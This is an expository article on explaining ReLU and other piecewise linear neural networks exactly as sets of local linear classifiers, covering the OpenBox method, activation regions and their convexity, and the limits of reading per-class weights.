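# Explaining piecewise linear neural networks by the features that define their decision boundaries

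## Linear classifiers, ReLU networks and what an explanation is for

A piecewise linear neural network is built from units whose output, plotted against their input, consists of straight-line pieces. The best-known such unit is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. Each of these networks is exactly equal to a collection of linear classifiers, each valid in its own part of the input space, although people commonly call the networks black boxes because anyone can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Statisticians have long read the weights of a linear classifier as the reasons for its decisions, and Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proposed reading a neural network the same way, piece by piece, in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Whether the result explains the network depends a good deal on what the explanation is for.

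### Linear classifiers and their weights

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It works on features, which are numbers that describe the input: the brightness of a pixel, a patient's lung capacity, how often a word occurs. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on computational linguistics, take film reviews as their example and ask whether a review is positive or negative. Their classifier has six features, but two are enough to show how it works. Let $x_1$ be the number of positive words in the review ("great", "enjoyable") and $x_2$ the number of negative ones. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant, the bias:

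$$z = 2.5\,x_1 - 5.0\,x_2 + 0.1$$

The result $z$ is the score, or logit. The classifier labels the review positive if $z$ is above zero and negative if it is below zero. A review with three positive words and two negative ones scores 7.5 − 10 + 0.1 = −2.4, so the classifier labels it negative.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier is tied between two classes. Here the tie occurs at a score of zero, which gives the straight line $x_2 = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.02$. The two weights set the line's slope, which is 0.5 because one negative word cancels two positive ones. The bias shifts the line without changing its slope. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

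People understandably read these weights as reasons. Jurafsky and Martin describe a weight as the importance of its feature to the decision, with the sign showing whether the feature is evidence for or against the class. The contributions also add up exactly to the score: 7.5 from the positive words, −10 from the negative words and 0.1 from the bias. Because the weights are the same for every review, one can also work out how changing the review would have changed the result. A fourth positive word would have raised the score from −2.4 to 0.1 and changed the label.

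Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI*, call linear models "directly interpretable" for this sort of reason. The weights alone give a global reading of how the model behaves everywhere, while multiplying them by one input's feature values gives a local reading of how each feature contributed to the output for that input. The two readings can look quite different. In their example, a classifier uses lung capacity and exhaled carbon monoxide to separate synthetic patients with Covid-19 from those without. For a patient whose values are both close to average, the local contributions differ in size from the weights.

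The full version of the film-review classifier shows why such a reading is useful. Its other four features are the presence of the word "no", the count of first- and second-person pronouns, the presence of an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length. With all six features, the classifier gives the same review a score of 0.833 and labels it positive. But the length term alone contributes 0.7 × 4.19, or about 2.9, and without it the score would be about −2.1. So the classifier labels this review positive in part because it is 66 words and punctuation marks long, which most people would think a poor reason. These weights are only illustrative, but anyone who looks at a real classifier's weights can likewise find a poor reason and object to it.

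This works because there are six features and each has a plain meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a linear model may not be interpretable. When hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, a person will not understand it just by seeing every weight.

With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and its own bias, and therefore its own score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

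$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the two highest of six scores are 3.2 and 1.2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.74 and 0.10. Softmax exaggerates the gaps between scores but keeps their order, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability, and the boundary between two classes lies where their scores are equal.

The choice between two classes depends on the difference between their scores, and therefore on the difference between their weights. In a three-way version of the review example, an exclamation mark has weight 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral". It is strong evidence against a neutral review, and between positive and negative it favours positive by 0.4. Someone who looked only at the 3.1 would wrongly conclude that exclamation marks are strong evidence of a negative review.

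### Hidden layers, ReLU and piecewise linearity

Linear classifiers cannot do some very simple tasks. Course slides from Wellesley College use the standard example, exclusive or (XOR). Each of two inputs is 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the four cases are drawn as the corners of a square, the two corners with answer 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the two corners with answer 0.

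A neural network overcomes this limitation with hidden layers. A hidden layer is a row of units, called neurons, between the input and the output. Each neuron computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, adds its own bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. The next layer takes these neurons' outputs as its inputs. A network with many hidden layers is called deep.

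The activation function matters more than it may seem. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, two layers without one collapse into a single layer. Suppose the first layer turns the list of inputs $x$ into $h = Ax + a$, where $A$ is its table of weights and $a$ its list of biases, and the second layer turns $h$ into $Ch + c$. Putting the first formula into the second gives

$$\text{output} = Mx + m, \qquad \text{with } M = CA \text{ and } m = Ca + c$$

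This is another linear function, with weights $M$ and biases $m$, and a hundred linear layers would also reduce to one linear function. The extra power of a deep network therefore comes entirely from the functions applied between the layers.

ReLU, the function max(0, *z*), is about the smallest departure from linearity that works in a neural network. It leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its weighted sum is positive and "off" when it is negative.

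Two ReLU neurons solve the XOR problem. The first computes $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$, the second computes $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and the output is $h_1 - 2h_2$. For the inputs $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, this gives the correct XOR values 0, 1, 1 and 0. When $x_1 + x_2$ is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is on, and the output is $x_1 + x_2$. When the sum is greater than 1, both neurons are on, and the output is $2 - x_1 - x_2$. Each formula is linear, and the function bends along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, where the formula changes.

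That is what "piecewise linear" means. It is also the first problem with treating weights as reasons for the answer. The weight of $x_1$ is +1 in one piece and −1 in the next, so whether $x_1$ counts for or against the answer depends on where the input lies.

Chu and colleagues call a neural network piecewise linear if its activation functions consist of straight-line pieces. These functions include ReLU, its variants, and maxout, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Strictly, the network's class scores are piecewise linear but its probabilities are not, because the softmax function that produces them is curved. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't affect which class the network predicts.

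### Why the weights of a deep network resist reading

Reading a network's weights layer by layer can fail to explain what it computes, even for small networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives two examples, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a little algebra shows that the network outputs the larger of its two inputs. In the second, the weights are numbers like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and the notes say it is less clear what the network computes. They list outputs of 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

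These look like slightly inaccurate maxima, and multiplying out the weights partly confirms this. At (3, 2) all three neurons are on, and the network reduces to about $0.994\,x_1 - 0.002\,x_2 + 0.07$, which is nearly $x_1$. At (4, 9) the third neuron is off, and the network reduces to about $-0.005\,x_1 + 0.997\,x_2 + 0.07$, which is nearly $x_2$. But at (93, 4) a different neuron is off, and the formula is about $1.078\,x_1 - 0.951\,x_2 + 0.07$. The output is 96.55, while the maximum is 93. The second input should have no influence in this piece, but its coefficient is negative and almost as large in magnitude as the first input's.

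None of this is visible in the individual weights. A first-layer weight connects an input to a neuron, whose effect on the output depends on the second layer and on whether the neuron is on. A second-layer weight applies to a neuron's output, which, unlike an input such as "number of negative words", has no name or obvious meaning. With three neurons, one can do the multiplication by hand. But in a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, a million paths lead from each input to each score, and a path contributes only if every neuron along it is on.

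### Two approximate ways to explain a prediction

Most of the tools that people use on such networks avoid this arithmetic. Two of them serve as the usual comparison for exact methods.

The first is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents that model's few features as the explanation. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier, but the explanation is an approximation and can be wrong where the classifier's function bends sharply.

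Gradient saliency uses the network's internals. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from the linear case, where the size of a weight shows how much a pixel matters. They noted that this reasoning does not carry over directly to a deep network, so they used the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. A single backward pass computes all the derivatives, and their sizes, laid out as an image, form a saliency map.

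Chu and colleagues object that neither method guarantees that its explanation matches what the network does. They also cite work by Ghorbani that found many explanation methods to be fragile, meaning they can give very different explanations for two images that look the same to a person and that the network classifies alike.

### What people want from an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide when to trust a model. One of their cases was a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. An approximate explanation was good enough for this purpose, since a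 few weighted words made obvious a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

A person affected by a decision wants a different kind of explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *Automated credit assessment*, held that the person must be able to understand and challenge such a decision. That requires a description of the procedure "actually applied", including which personal data it used and how. The court suggested that telling people how much different data would have changed the result could help, and it ruled that handing over an algorithm is not enough. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* interprets the judgment to mean that even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure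 is insufficient.

These demands are in tension. A description of the procedure actually applied has to be true of the model, which counts against approximations. A person also has to be able to follow it, which counts against giving the whole mechanism. Ribeiro and colleagues had already noticed this difficulty. An explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is a complete description of the model, which is usually too complex for anyone to read. A two-feature linear classifier avoids this problem because its complete description fits on one line.

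A piecewise linear network is an awkward case in between. A set of linear classifiers describes it completely, and people already accept such classifiers as readable, but there may be a great many of them, and each may have as many weights as an image has pixels. Does writing a network exactly as a set of linear classifiers explain it?

Chu and colleagues argue that the weights defining a network's decision boundaries are its interpretation, so giving those weights explains the network. A second view is that this exact description explains nothing until someone simplifies it. A third is that an explanation must be short, and should be a minimal set of input features whose values alone fix the decision. A fourth is that the meaningful features are in the network's hidden layers, and that weights on the raw inputs are the wrong place to look.

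## How a piecewise linear network is rewritten as a set of linear classifiers

A piecewise linear network can be rewritten as a set of linear classifiers. This is a theorem, and its proof takes little more than matrix multiplication. The four views differ on how useful the rewriting is.

### From many layers to one set of weights

When an input passes through a ReLU network, each hidden neuron is either on or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern. ReLU is awkward in algebra because it combines two formulas, but for a fixed pattern only one of them applies to each neuron. ReLU multiplies a neuron's weighted sum by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off.

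For a whole layer, these ones and zeros form a diagonal matrix, a square table that has them along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Write $h^{(0)} = x$ for the input, $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ for the weights and biases of layer $l$, and $D^{(l)}$ for the diagonal matrix of its states. Then

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(l)} = \max(0,\, z^{(l)}) = D^{(l)}z^{(l)}$$

The last step is an equality and involves no approximation. As long as the pattern stays the same, the only non-linear operation in the network is multiplication by a fixed matrix. That leaves a stack of linear layers, which collapses into one. With two hidden layers, the class scores are

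$$W^{(3)}D^{(2)}\bigl(W^{(2)}D^{(1)}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}) + b^{(2)}\bigr) + b^{(3)} = \hat W x + \hat b$$

where

$$\hat W = W^{(3)}D^{(2)}W^{(2)}D^{(1)}W^{(1)}, \qquad \hat b = W^{(3)}D^{(2)}W^{(2)}D^{(1)}b^{(1)} + W^{(3)}D^{(2)}b^{(2)} + b^{(3)}$$

More layers only lengthen the products. With $L$ hidden layers,

$$\hat W = W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}W^{(L)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}, \qquad \hat b = b^{(L+1)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}\cdots W^{(l+1)}D^{(l)}\,b^{(l)}$$

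*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) derives the result in this form. Chu and colleagues had already derived an equivalent result for piecewise linear activation functions in general. The result is a closed-form expression containing only the network's weights and biases, plus ones and zeros found by running the input through the network once. Unlike LIME, it requires no sampling or fitting.

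The matrix $\hat W$ has one row for each class and one column for each input feature. Chu and colleagues call the entries of a class's row its decision features. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) derives the same formula from the theory of splines, which are functions pieced together from simpler ones. It describes each row as a template. To score a class, the network multiplies each input feature by the matching entry in that class's template, adds up the products, and adds a bias.

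Each entry of $\hat W$ combines all the paths from one input to one score. Listing the paths individually is impractical, since a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten classes has 7.8 billion such paths. Multiplying the matrices layer by layer takes about 16 million multiplications for the same network, by the operation count that Chu and colleagues give, which a computer can do easily.

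Computing gradients is an even quicker way to get the decision features. While the pattern stays fixed, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so its row of $\hat W$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the input. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues therefore show the magnitudes of these numbers. The rewriting also gives the bias, which is needed to reproduce the score exactly, and specifies precisely which other inputs the same weights apply to.

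### Why each region is convex

The weights apply to every input with the same activation pattern. These inputs form a region, and the classifier with weights $\hat W$ and biases $\hat b$ is the region's local linear classifier. Chu and colleagues prove that every region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

The proof turns each neuron's state into a linear inequality. A neuron in the first hidden layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, so it is on when $w \cdot x + b > 0$ and off when $w \cdot x + b \le 0$. Each state therefore holds for the inputs on one side of a hyperplane. For inputs that satisfy all the first-layer inequalities, the outputs of the first layer are $D^{(1)}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)})$, which is linear in $x$. The weighted sums of the second layer are then also linear in $x$, so the states of its neurons can be written as linear inequalities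 too. The same argument applies to every later layer.

A region is therefore the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality per hidden neuron. Each inequality defines a half-space, which is convex. The region is the intersection of these half-spaces, and it is also convex because the line segment between any two of its points stays inside every half-space.

The proof can use the pattern to write down the inequalities that define it without being circular, as Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The first-layer inequalities do not depend on any pattern. An input that satisfies them has the assumed first-layer states, so the second-layer formulas are correct for that input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

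Chu and colleagues call the resulting flat-sided shape a convex polytope, although many mathematicians keep that term for bounded shapes and a region can extend to infinity. Decision features are meant to explain why the local classifier produced its output, while the input weights in the inequalities, or region-boundary features, are meant to explain why that classifier, rather than another, applied to the input.

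### A network with three hidden neurons

A small network shows all of this at work. It has two inputs, two neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 2), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + 2h_2 - 1)$$

$$\text{score} = 2 - h_3$$

The network assigns an input to the positive class if the score is above zero and to the negative class if it is below. In matrix form, the weights and biases are

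$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; b^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\; b^{(2)} = -1, \quad W^{(3)} = -1,\; b^{(3)} = 2$$

Take the input (2.5, 0.5). Here $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and $h_3 = 3$, so all three neurons are on and the score is −1. With every diagonal entry equal to 1, the closed form gives

$$\hat W = -\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat b = 4 + 1 + 2 = 7$$

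The local classifier is $7 - 3x_1 - x_2$, which gives −1 at (2.5, 0.5). If $h_2$ is off and the other two are on, the second diagonal entry of $D^{(1)}$ becomes 0, which removes the second row of $W^{(1)}$ from the sum and leaves weights of (−1, +1). The classifiers for the other activation patterns are found the same way.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Inequalities that define the region | Weights | Score |
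|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | $x_1 > x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 > 2$, $3x_1 + x_2 > 5$ | (−3, −1) | $7 - 3x_1 - x_2$ |
| on | off | on | $x_1 - x_2 > 1$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ | (−1, +1) | $3 - x_1 + x_2$ |
| off | on | on | $x_1 \le x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 > 2.5$ | (−2, −2) | $7 - 2x_1 - 2x_2$ |
| on | on | off | $x_1 > x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 > 2$, $3x_1 + x_2 \le 5$ | (0, 0) | 2 |
| on | off | off | $0 < x_1 - x_2 \le 1$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ | (0, 0) | 2 |
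| off | on | off | $x_1 \le x_2$, $2 < x_1 + x_2 \le 2.5$ | (0, 0) | 2 |
| off | off | off | $x_1 \le x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ | (0, 0) | 2 |
| off | off | on | none: this pattern cannot occur | | |

Three neurons allow eight patterns, but only seven occur, because when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both off, the weighted sum of $h_3$ is −1 and $h_3$ cannot be on. Earlier layers constrain later ones like this in any deep network. Sudjianto and colleagues built an example with two neurons followed by four, which allows 64 patterns, and found 22 regions. Where only the first of the two early neurons is on, the four later neurons switch on when that early neuron's output passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 respectively. No input there can turn on the neuron with the 0.9 threshold while leaving the one with the 0.3 threshold off.

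The seven regions share four distinct classifiers. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, consists of three straight pieces joined end to end. The middle piece follows the line $3x_1 + x_2 = 7$ from (1.75, 1.75) to (2.5, −0.5). The boundary continues up and to the left from the first point along $x_1 + x_2 = 3.5$, and down and to the left from the second along $x_1 - x_2 = 3$. A local classifier's line is part of the network's decision boundary only inside that classifier's region. For example, the point (3, −2) is also on the line $3x_1 + x_2 = 7$, but a different classifier applies there and the score is −2.

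The weight of $x_2$ is +1 in one region, −1 in another and −2 in a third. With $x_1$ fixed at 2, the score goes from −1 to 1 and back to −1 as $x_2$ rises from −2 to 0 to 2. The decision features show $x_2$ counting towards the positive class at (2, −2) and counting against it, with twice the weight, at (2, 2). Both descriptions are exact at those points, but neither shows that the network assigns intermediate values of $x_2$ to the positive class.

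At (0, 0) the decision features are (0, 0). The score of 2 comes entirely from the bias, so the weights don't explain the decision. The input still matters, because moving $x_1$ from 0 to 4 lowers the score to −5. The point (0, 0) is in the positive class because it lies in a region where $h_3$ is off. Only the inequalities that define the region show this, so decisions on inputs like this one can be explained only by the region-boundary features.

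The closed form implies that when a single neuron changes state, each row of $\hat W$ changes by a multiple of that neuron's region-boundary features. For example, the weights (−3, −1) and (−1, +1) belong to regions that differ only in whether $h_2$ is on, and their difference, (−2, −2), is a multiple of the weights (1, 1) in $h_2$'s inequality. The classifiers of neighbouring regions therefore agree along the edge between those regions, so the score is continuous.

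### Redundant inequalities

Each of the seven regions starts with three inequalities, one per neuron, for a total of 21. The table shows only 18 because three are redundant. For example, if $x_1 - x_2 > 1$, then $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ follows automatically, so $h_1$'s inequality is redundant in that region. Chu and colleagues remove such inequalities with Caron's existing method before reading the region-boundary features. An inequality is redundant if no point violates it while satisfying all the others. Checking for such a point is a linear programming problem, a standard type that computers solve quickly.

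Removing redundant inequalities makes a big difference in a large network. *DeepShare* (Bornfeld and Avidan, 2025) reports 491,520 ReLUs in a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, when it runs on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-100 dataset. Each region of that network therefore starts with 491,520 inequalities in 3,072 variables.

Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that most of a large network's inequalities are redundant for a typical region. In a fully connected ReLU network with $d$ inputs, a region has at most $2d$ faces on average, however wide or deep the network is, for all weights except a set of probability zero. In a grid of squares, for example, $d$ is 2 and each square has four sides. The proof adds the network's neurons one at a time and shows that each new neuron's boundary splits enough regions to keep the average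 at or below $2d$. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, but if the bound also held for them, the average region of that ResNet-18 would have at most 6,144 faces, and about 79 of every 80 inequalities would be redundant.

That is still far too many for a person to read. The average also counts every region equally, including those that no real input falls into. In their experiments, Gaines and Bi found that regions containing data points tended to have more neighbours than the rest.

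The boundary of a first-layer neuron, where its weighted sum is zero, is a hyperplane. A later neuron's boundary is flat within each region of the layers before it, but can bend where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*). In the small network, the boundary of $h_3$ follows $x_1 - x_2 = 1$, then $3x_1 + x_2 = 5$, then $x_1 + x_2 = 2.5$, and turns at the two points where it crosses the boundaries of $h_2$ and $h_1$. The region-boundary features of a later neuron therefore differ from region to region, as the decision features do.

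### Activation regions and linear regions

Four of the seven regions in the example have the same classifier, the constant 2. They adjoin one another, so the network's scores alone don't reveal the boundaries between them. So far, "region" has meant an activation region, which is a set of inputs with the same activation pattern. A maximal linear region is a connected area, as large as possible, on which the network computes a single linear function. The example has seven activation regions but four maximal linear regions, because the four regions with the constant classifier form a single maximal linear region.

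Hanin and Rolnick complain that the literature often confuses activation regions with linear regions. They prove that a network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and they describe two ways in which activation regions merge. In the first, every neuron in a layer is off, so no information about the input reaches later layers. This happens in the example when $h_3$, the only neuron in the second hidden layer, is off. In the second, the weights happen to give two neighbouring regions the same function. They also show that for typical weights most activation regions have their own linear function, so the two counts are usually close.

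Linear regions, also, can be non-convex, so the convexity proof does not extend to them. Stargalla and colleagues give the example $f(x, y) = \max(-y, \min(0, -x))$, which equals $-y$ on a non-convex area spanning 225 of the 360 degrees around the origin. They found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in published work, and the number of regions can depend on the definition. A network they give for this function has seven activation patterns, but two occur only along a half-line, so only five regions have any area. The function has three distinct linear pieces, but covering the plane with convex regions on which it is linear takes at least four.

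For explanations, it matters that the local weights and biases depend only on the function the network computes, while the activation regions also depend on how the network is built. Two networks that give the same scores everywhere can have different activation regions, but they have the same decision features everywhere except at inputs exactly on an edge. For example, adding two identical neurons with outgoing weights of +1 and −1 leaves the scores unchanged because their effects cancel, but their shared boundary splits existing regions. Chu and colleagues index their classifiers by activation pattern, so they would list the same classifier on both sides of the split.

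The sizes of region-boundary features are also arbitrary. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes a standard symmetry of ReLU networks, in which multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, if $h_1$ became $\max(0,\, 10x_1 - 10x_2)$ and its outgoing weight became 0.1, its region-boundary features would grow from (1, −1) to (10, −10), but every score would stay the same. Only the proportions among a neuron's region-boundary features are meaningful, so their sizes can't be usefully compared between neurons.

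### Other activation functions and other layers

The derivation requires each part of the network to be a linear function of its input, plus perhaps a constant, once that part's state is fixed. Many common components meet this condition.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number, such as 0.1, where an ordinary ReLU replaces them with zero. Its diagonal matrix therefore contains ones and 0.1s. No neuron is completely off, so the classifier whose weights are all zero no longer occurs. If all three neurons in the example were leaky, the classifier for inputs such as (0, 0) would have weights of (−0.03, −0.01).

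Chu and colleagues treat the general case, in which an activation function has several straight pieces, each with its own slope and intercept. The slopes go into the diagonal matrix and the intercepts into the biases. Hard tanh, for instance, equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. When a neuron is on the middle piece, its input must satisfy two inequalities, one for each end of the piece. Each region is therefore defined by up to two inequalities per neuron, and is still convex.

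Max pooling outputs the largest of several neighbouring outputs of a layer, much as a maxout unit outputs the largest of its weighted sums. In both cases, the state specifies which value is largest. Balestriero and Baraniuk write max pooling as a matrix with a single 1 in each row, which selects that value. The selected value must be at least as large as each of the others, and each comparison adds one linear inequality.

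The same method works for convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image and compute a weighted sum at each position. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) explains that a convolutional layer is a special case of a fully connected layer, with a weight matrix that is mostly zeros and repeats the same few numbers.

A residual network adds connections that skip a layer. In the simplest version, a layer's output is $D^{(l)}(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)})$ plus $S^{(l)}h^{(l-1)}$, where $S^{(l)}$ is the matrix of the skip connection. Each factor $D^{(l)}W^{(l)}$ in the formula for $\hat W$ therefore becomes $D^{(l)}W^{(l)} + S^{(l)}$. The skip connection carries a layer's input forward even if all the layer's neurons are off, so such a layer no longer forces the decision features to zero. Balestriero and Baraniuk use the same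 formula to explain why skip connections help very deep networks. Without skip connections, the matrix product tends towards zero as layers are added.

Sigmoid units do not meet the condition because the sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-u})$, is not straight over any interval. Its slope is 0.25 at $u = 0$, for example, and about 0.20 at $u = 1$. A sigmoid unit therefore has no finite list of linear states. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that piecewise linear networks can approximate a sigmoid network as closely as one likes. The resulting linear classifiers would exactly match the approximation, but not the original network. Attention and the smooth activation functions of many language models raise the same difficulty.

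### With several classes, only differences count

The closed form gives each class its own row of weights, and it is tempting to read each row as the reasons for that class. But the network's probabilities do not determine the individual rows. Let $w_c$ be the row for class $c$ in some region, and add the same vector $u$ to every class's row. The softmax probability of class $c$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{(w_c + u)\cdot x + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{(w_j + u)\cdot x + b_j}} = \frac{e^{u \cdot x}\, e^{w_c \cdot x + b_c}}{e^{u \cdot x}\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}} = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot x + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}}$$

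The factor $e^{u \cdot x}$ cancels, so the probabilities do not change. *Softmax and robust regressions*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, makes the same point for ordinary linear classifiers with two classes. This is why logistic regression, the usual two-class method, fits the difference between the two weight vectors directly.

Someone can exploit this freedom to add a chosen pattern $u$ to a neural network's decision features. Two extra ReLU neurons are enough to compute $u \cdot x$, because $\max(0, u\cdot x) - \max(0, -u\cdot x) = u \cdot x$, and later layers can pass both outputs along unchanged. If the result is added to every score, the network behaves as before, but $u$ now appears in the decision features of every class. If $u$ is a picture of a duck, every class's weights will show a faint duck. Training does not rule this out, since the original and altered networks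 fit the data equally well. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) observes more generally that adding the same function to all the scores can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) treats this as a weakness of explanation methods that work from the scores.

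The differences between rows are immune, because $u$ cancels when one row is subtracted from another. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, a follow-up to the 2018 paper, accordingly define decision features by differences:

$$D_{c,c'} = w_c - w_{c'}, \qquad \ln\frac{p_c}{p_{c'}} = D_{c,c'} \cdot x + b_c - b_{c'}$$

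Within a region, $D_{c,c'}$ contains the weights of the boundary between classes $c$ and $c'$. A positive entry means that raising the feature makes $c$ more likely relative to $c'$. To get one vector per class, they average over the other $C - 1$ classes:

$$D_c = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} D_{c,c'}$$

This equals the class's own row minus the average of the other rows. It is the same for every input in a region, and adding $u$ to every row does not change it.

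A feature with a positive weight in $D_c$ can still favour another class over class $c$, because an average can be positive when one of its terms is negative. Cong and colleagues therefore overstate when they say that such features support class $c$ over any other class. In Jurafsky and Martin's three-way review classifier, the exclamation mark's pairwise differences for "negative" are −0.4 against "positive" and 8.4 against "neutral", which average 4.0. The average makes an exclamation mark look like strong evidence for a negative review, although the exclamation mark slightly favours "positive" over "negative". The average is therefore misleading as an explanation of why the classifier chose "negative" over "positive", and the pairwise difference between those two classes is the right quantity to use.

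## The view that the exact decision features are the explanation

In a 2018 paper, Chu and colleagues proposed a method called OpenBox and a definition of interpretation. They wrote that an interpretation of a network is the set of decision features that define its decision boundary, and they called a model interpretable if it gives those features explicitly, in closed form.

### The definition and its two requirements

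Chu and colleagues took the definition from the usual treatment of linear models, citing Christopher Bishop's textbook on pattern recognition. They also required explanations to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations.

Chu and colleagues set both requirements because of faults they found in earlier work. Some researchers had trained a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate a network. But a simpler model may fail to imitate a complicated one, and then its explanation describes something other than the network. Other researchers had visualised what individual hidden neurons respond to. Chu and colleagues thought this gave useful impressions of single neurons but no quantitative account of the whole network.

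OpenBox explains each classification in two parts, using the decision features to explain the class and the region-boundary features to explain why that local classifier applied. It fully meets the exactness requirement but only partly meets the consistency requirement. Two inputs in the same region get identical explanations, which Chu and colleagues call group-wise consistency. But two inputs on opposite sides of a region boundary can get different explanations, however close together they are. In the three-neuron network, crossing the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ can change the weights from (−1, +1) to (−3, −1), which reverses the sign of the weight on $x_2$.

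### The case for the definition

Inside a region, a piecewise linear network is a linear classifier, so someone who accepts weights as the reasons for a logistic regression's decision needs a special argument to reject them here. If the exact decision features are absurd, the fault is in the network, because those are the weights it uses, whereas an absurd explanation from LIME could also come from LIME's approximation. Two people who compute the exact features for the same network and input will also get the same numbers.

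Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) built on OpenBox and defended a similar view in *How to Explain Neural Networks*. They count piecewise linear models as white boxes. They want an explanation to be complete, meaning faithful to the model over the entire input space. They argue that a complete explanation of a classifier is equivalent to its decision boundary, because knowing the boundary and the class on each side is the same as knowing how the model labels every input. This is true, but an endless table of inputs and labels would also be complete in this sense, and nobody would call that an explanation. The argument supports exactness but doesn't settle whether a person could read the result.

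More recently, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) defended this view in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. They turned a network into an exactly equivalent decision tree and used the tree to compute what they call ground truth feature importance. They then compared these scores with those of three popular methods, LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. The methods disagreed, more so in complex cases, and where the right answer was known in advance, only the exact method gave it. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings, so a comparison like this may favour whichever meaning the researcher prefers. They also concede that their trees may be too complex to understand, because each question in a tree can involve many features. They therefore summarise the trees as importance scores.

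### How OpenBox lists the regions

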